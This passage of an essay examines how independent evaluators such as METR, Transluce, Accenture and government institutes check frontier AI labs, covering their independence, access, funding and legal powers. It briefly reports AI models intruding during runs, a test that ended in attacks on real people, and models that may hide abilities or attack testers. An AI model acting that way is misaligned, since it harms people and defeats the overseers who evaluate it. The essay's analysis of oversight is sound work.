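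OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Even if both statements are true, the critics could still be right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but not Altman's stronger promise.

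Security is one argument for OpenAI's caution, because a company's chat history brings together facts that its security team tries to keep apart, and one stolen account could expose them all. But Anthropic faces the same danger and started by sharing everything outside certain excluded categories, whereas OpenAI shares what each assessment seems to need. An assessor at OpenAI therefore has to know what to ask for, which is hard when the purpose is to find problems that nobody has noticed. Transluce plans to publish refused requests, which will help outsiders judge the refusals but won't cover records that assessors didn't know to request.

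### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because of METR's social ties, money, size and lack of power. Gyges wrote this in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators but before the company announced the terms.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to turn down an audit. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free tokens. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from, and more recently a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges concedes that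 nobody can prove Coefficient Giving meant that money for METR.

METR says it has accepted no money from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure is useful, but it doesn't make it easier for evaluators to harshly criticize a friend's work.

The tokens that labs give METR are a problem for its independence. In March, thieves used a stolen METR key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits, so a lab's gifts can be large. METR can't pay salaries with them, but it would have to cut back its research if the labs stopped giving them. Anthropic's own criteria say an evaluator shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. METR doesn't fully meet that standard, at least if it would struggle to replace the tokens.

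METR's publications are better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. Anthropic had reason to dislike METR's conclusion in November that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. On 20 October, METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's August risk report, under older terms that let Anthropic block publication. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but credited this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write this. Both reviews still found the risk low, and nobody has yet seen what METR would do if it thought Anthropic had to stop something valuable.

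Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees for METR and questions whether it has even a handful of relevant staff. That understates the number, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff. But six of them would be about a quarter of that group, and METR has agreed to work inside OpenAI as well.

Six people are too few to notice everything that goes wrong at a company of thousands, but they can test particular claims about safety by sampling. Anthropic searched about 481 million old transcripts for misconduct. Six people reading one a minute in working hours would need more than 600 years to do the same. But if one run in 23,500 contains an intrusion, as in Anthropic's first search, a random sample of about 70,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At the same pace, the team could read that many in about five weeks. Real transcripts take longer than a minute to read, so the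 team would need AI tools, and METR found that such tools were often unreliable at OpenAI.

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic says the team works under an enforceable contract, which is more than Gyges expected. But a contract lasts only as long as both sides renew it, and an evaluator that wants renewal has a reason to be agreeable.

### Auditors, specialists and government institutes

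A large commercial firm could solve the problem of size. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture and its AI unit Faculty to evaluate models, attack them as an adversary would, and verify safeguards. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this area over five years. Accenture is also too big to depend on one client. However, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and an auditor that hopes for more work has the same reason as METR to be agreeable, as well as a financial one. Anthropic would prefer money from a pooled fund or a government, but says neither exists yet.

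Commercial auditors already know how to examine access logs, staff vetting and compliance with written policies, but they may be worse at judging whether a model is hiding an ability. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Results also depend on the software around a model, since good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A firm using the wrong set-up could therefore miss an ability even if it ran the test on a thousand machines.

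Evaluating biological risk requires specialists. In July, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a trial review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from novel ones was low but quite uncertain. Experts can evidently learn a lot from documents and questions without running the model themselves, which also means they don't need access to its weights.

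Officials with security clearance at government institutes can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes, which no company or nonprofit can easily do. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also don't rely on labs for their budgets. But they test models by agreement with the developers, and both have at times been short of time or access.

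A government tester isn't necessarily careful or politically independent. AISI left internet access on during the July test that ended in attacks on real people. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals, and a lab may hesitate to show a weakness to a department that can punish it. Nonprofits and governments also aren't entirely separate sources of scrutiny, since METR lists AISI among its funders and has a contract with the European AI Office.

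| | Depth of access | Vetting and security | Expertise | Independence | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own team | Deepest | The lab's own checks and machines | Best knowledge of its own models | Little; the lab pays and promotes them | Yes, by reassigning or dismissing people |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the lab's risk team | METR's hiring checks, Anthropic's hardware | Strong on AI agents and loss of control | No cash from labs, but free tokens and social ties | Yes, within the terms of the contract |
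| Accenture at Anthropic | More limited than METR's so far | A large firm's controls | Broad; strongest on procedures | Not dependent on one client, but Anthropic pays | Yes, within the terms of the contract |
| UK and US institutes | Often a short test before release | Government clearance | Weapons, hacking and classified threats | Free of labs' money but not of politics | Yes, where access is voluntary |

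METR (2026) reports that its vetting consists of background and reference checks at hiring. That is reasonable for a nonprofit, but a patient state could get an agent through such checks. Government security clearances are harder to get, though spies have obtained them.

The bodies are good at different things, so a lab should divide the work among them. Its own team is best placed to do most of the elicitation, since it can use every version of the model. An embedded nonprofit can check that work and review the procedures around it. Government testers should run the weapons tests that need classified knowledge, and commercial auditors can check security controls without access to a helpful-only model. Dividing the work this way gives each body less to leak. However, the developer can end every arrangement in the table, so the comparison with banking fails on that point.

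### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors station inside the largest banks. Like a bank, a frontier lab knows far more about its own risks than anyone outside, and its failure can hurt people who never did business with it. Both evaluators and bank examiners move among competitors and have to keep each one's secrets.

But a bank can't dismiss its examiner. US law lets supervisors examine a bank and order changes, and it makes obstructing an examination a crime. METR can ask questions and publish what it finds, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. Prosecutors and courts send people to prison, not bank regulators as Gyges says, but bank supervisors still have far more power than METR.

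The comparison is more helpful on funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many of the largest US banks, is funded by fees from the banks it examines, and a bank that dislikes a finding can't cut its fee. An evaluator can therefore take industry money and remain independent, provided that the company under examination doesn't decide how much to pay or whom to pay. A compulsory levy on frontier labs could fund evaluators' staff and tokens in the same way.

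METR can publish its conclusions, subject to redaction, whereas bank examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential. Because METR has no power to give labs orders, publicity is its main way of getting them to change.

Legal power doesn't prevent examiners from growing too close to the institutions they supervise. In 2014, ProPublica and *This American Life* published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Federal Reserve examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. In the recordings, some of her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge the bank. Supervisors whose careers lie outside the institution they examine can rotate to another before they grow too comfortable. Rotation is harder for METR because there are only a handful of frontier labs and few people qualified to examine them, and each move brings one lab's secrets closer to a rival.

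### What the law requires

European law goes furthest and provides the clearest exception to the general rule that a developer can end an outsider's access. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them adequately against theft. It also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

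The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for a lack of qualified evaluators could come to cover many models, because developers have some say in who counts as qualified. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, which leaves room for dispute.

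The Code's security duties are more specific. A signatory has to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It has to limit and regularly review who can reach unreleased weights, and run background checks on people who could get access to them. An embedded evaluator with that kind of access would presumably need the same checks as an employee. A cautious lawyer could read these duties as a reason to admit fewer evaluators, though nothing in them prevents a lab from admitting evaluators. The Code leaves the lab to reconcile its testing and security duties.

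California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The Act protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company who have the power to act. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it might not have helped an employee in Korbak's position. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes broadly similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

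No US federal law requires labs to admit outside testers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. A legal duty to host evaluators would answer Gyges's objection about power, especially if someone other than the lab chose and paid them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

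In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. The company was also preparing to go public. A leading company can benefit from rules it already follows and smaller rivals can't afford. That is a good reason for legislators to write the access rules themselves, but not a reason to reject embedded evaluators, whom many of Anthropic's critics also want.

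### When a lab's security staff refuse its testers

Even a legal right of entry would leave many decisions to people inside the lab. For example, testers might want a helpful-only model on a cluster where they can fine-tune it, and the security team might refuse. The published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover who decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but they contain no rule for settling this kind of dispute.

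OpenAI has published an appeal route for one outside group, Transluce, to use in disputes over access or redactions. A dispute goes first to a named contact, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. OpenAI's own testers would benefit from a similar route, since they are likely to be refused access more often.

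The final decision about access should belong to an executive who will be blamed for either a theft or a missed danger, rather than to the head of security or the head of testing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, deeper access was worth having if it added less than half a percentage point to the chance of theft. A head of security who answers only for thefts would refuse it even if it added just 0.3 points. The head of testing would accept an increase of 0.8 points if missed dangers were their only responsibility.

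Disputes over access also have to be settled quickly. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, so a week-long dispute would have used up half of them. A lab could require its security team to answer requests within a day or two and, if it refuses one, to offer the nearest arrangement it would accept, such as the same fine-tuning through an interface that never releases the weights. That would also show which requests conflict with security and which could be met with a suitable tool.

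The two teams would disagree less if they shared a threat model. The 2026 incidents suggest that labs didn't always have a shared one, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both guarded their evaluations less closely than their everyday internal use of models. Staff at both companies had thought hard about protecting the model, but less about the possibility that the model itself might attack during a test. OpenAI's planned rules cover stopping and restarting runs, but not who can start a test that security staff consider too risky.

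Labs could also count a security team's refusal to allow a test as part of the test result. If the test would have settled whether a model has a dangerous ability, blocking it means the lab still can't rule that ability out, and the lab should protect the model as if the ability were present. Anthropic and OpenAI have both strengthened security when they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. Security staff would then have to weigh the risk of the test against the burden of the extra protection, and managers who wanted a quick release couldn't use a refusal as an excuse to skip both the test and the protection.
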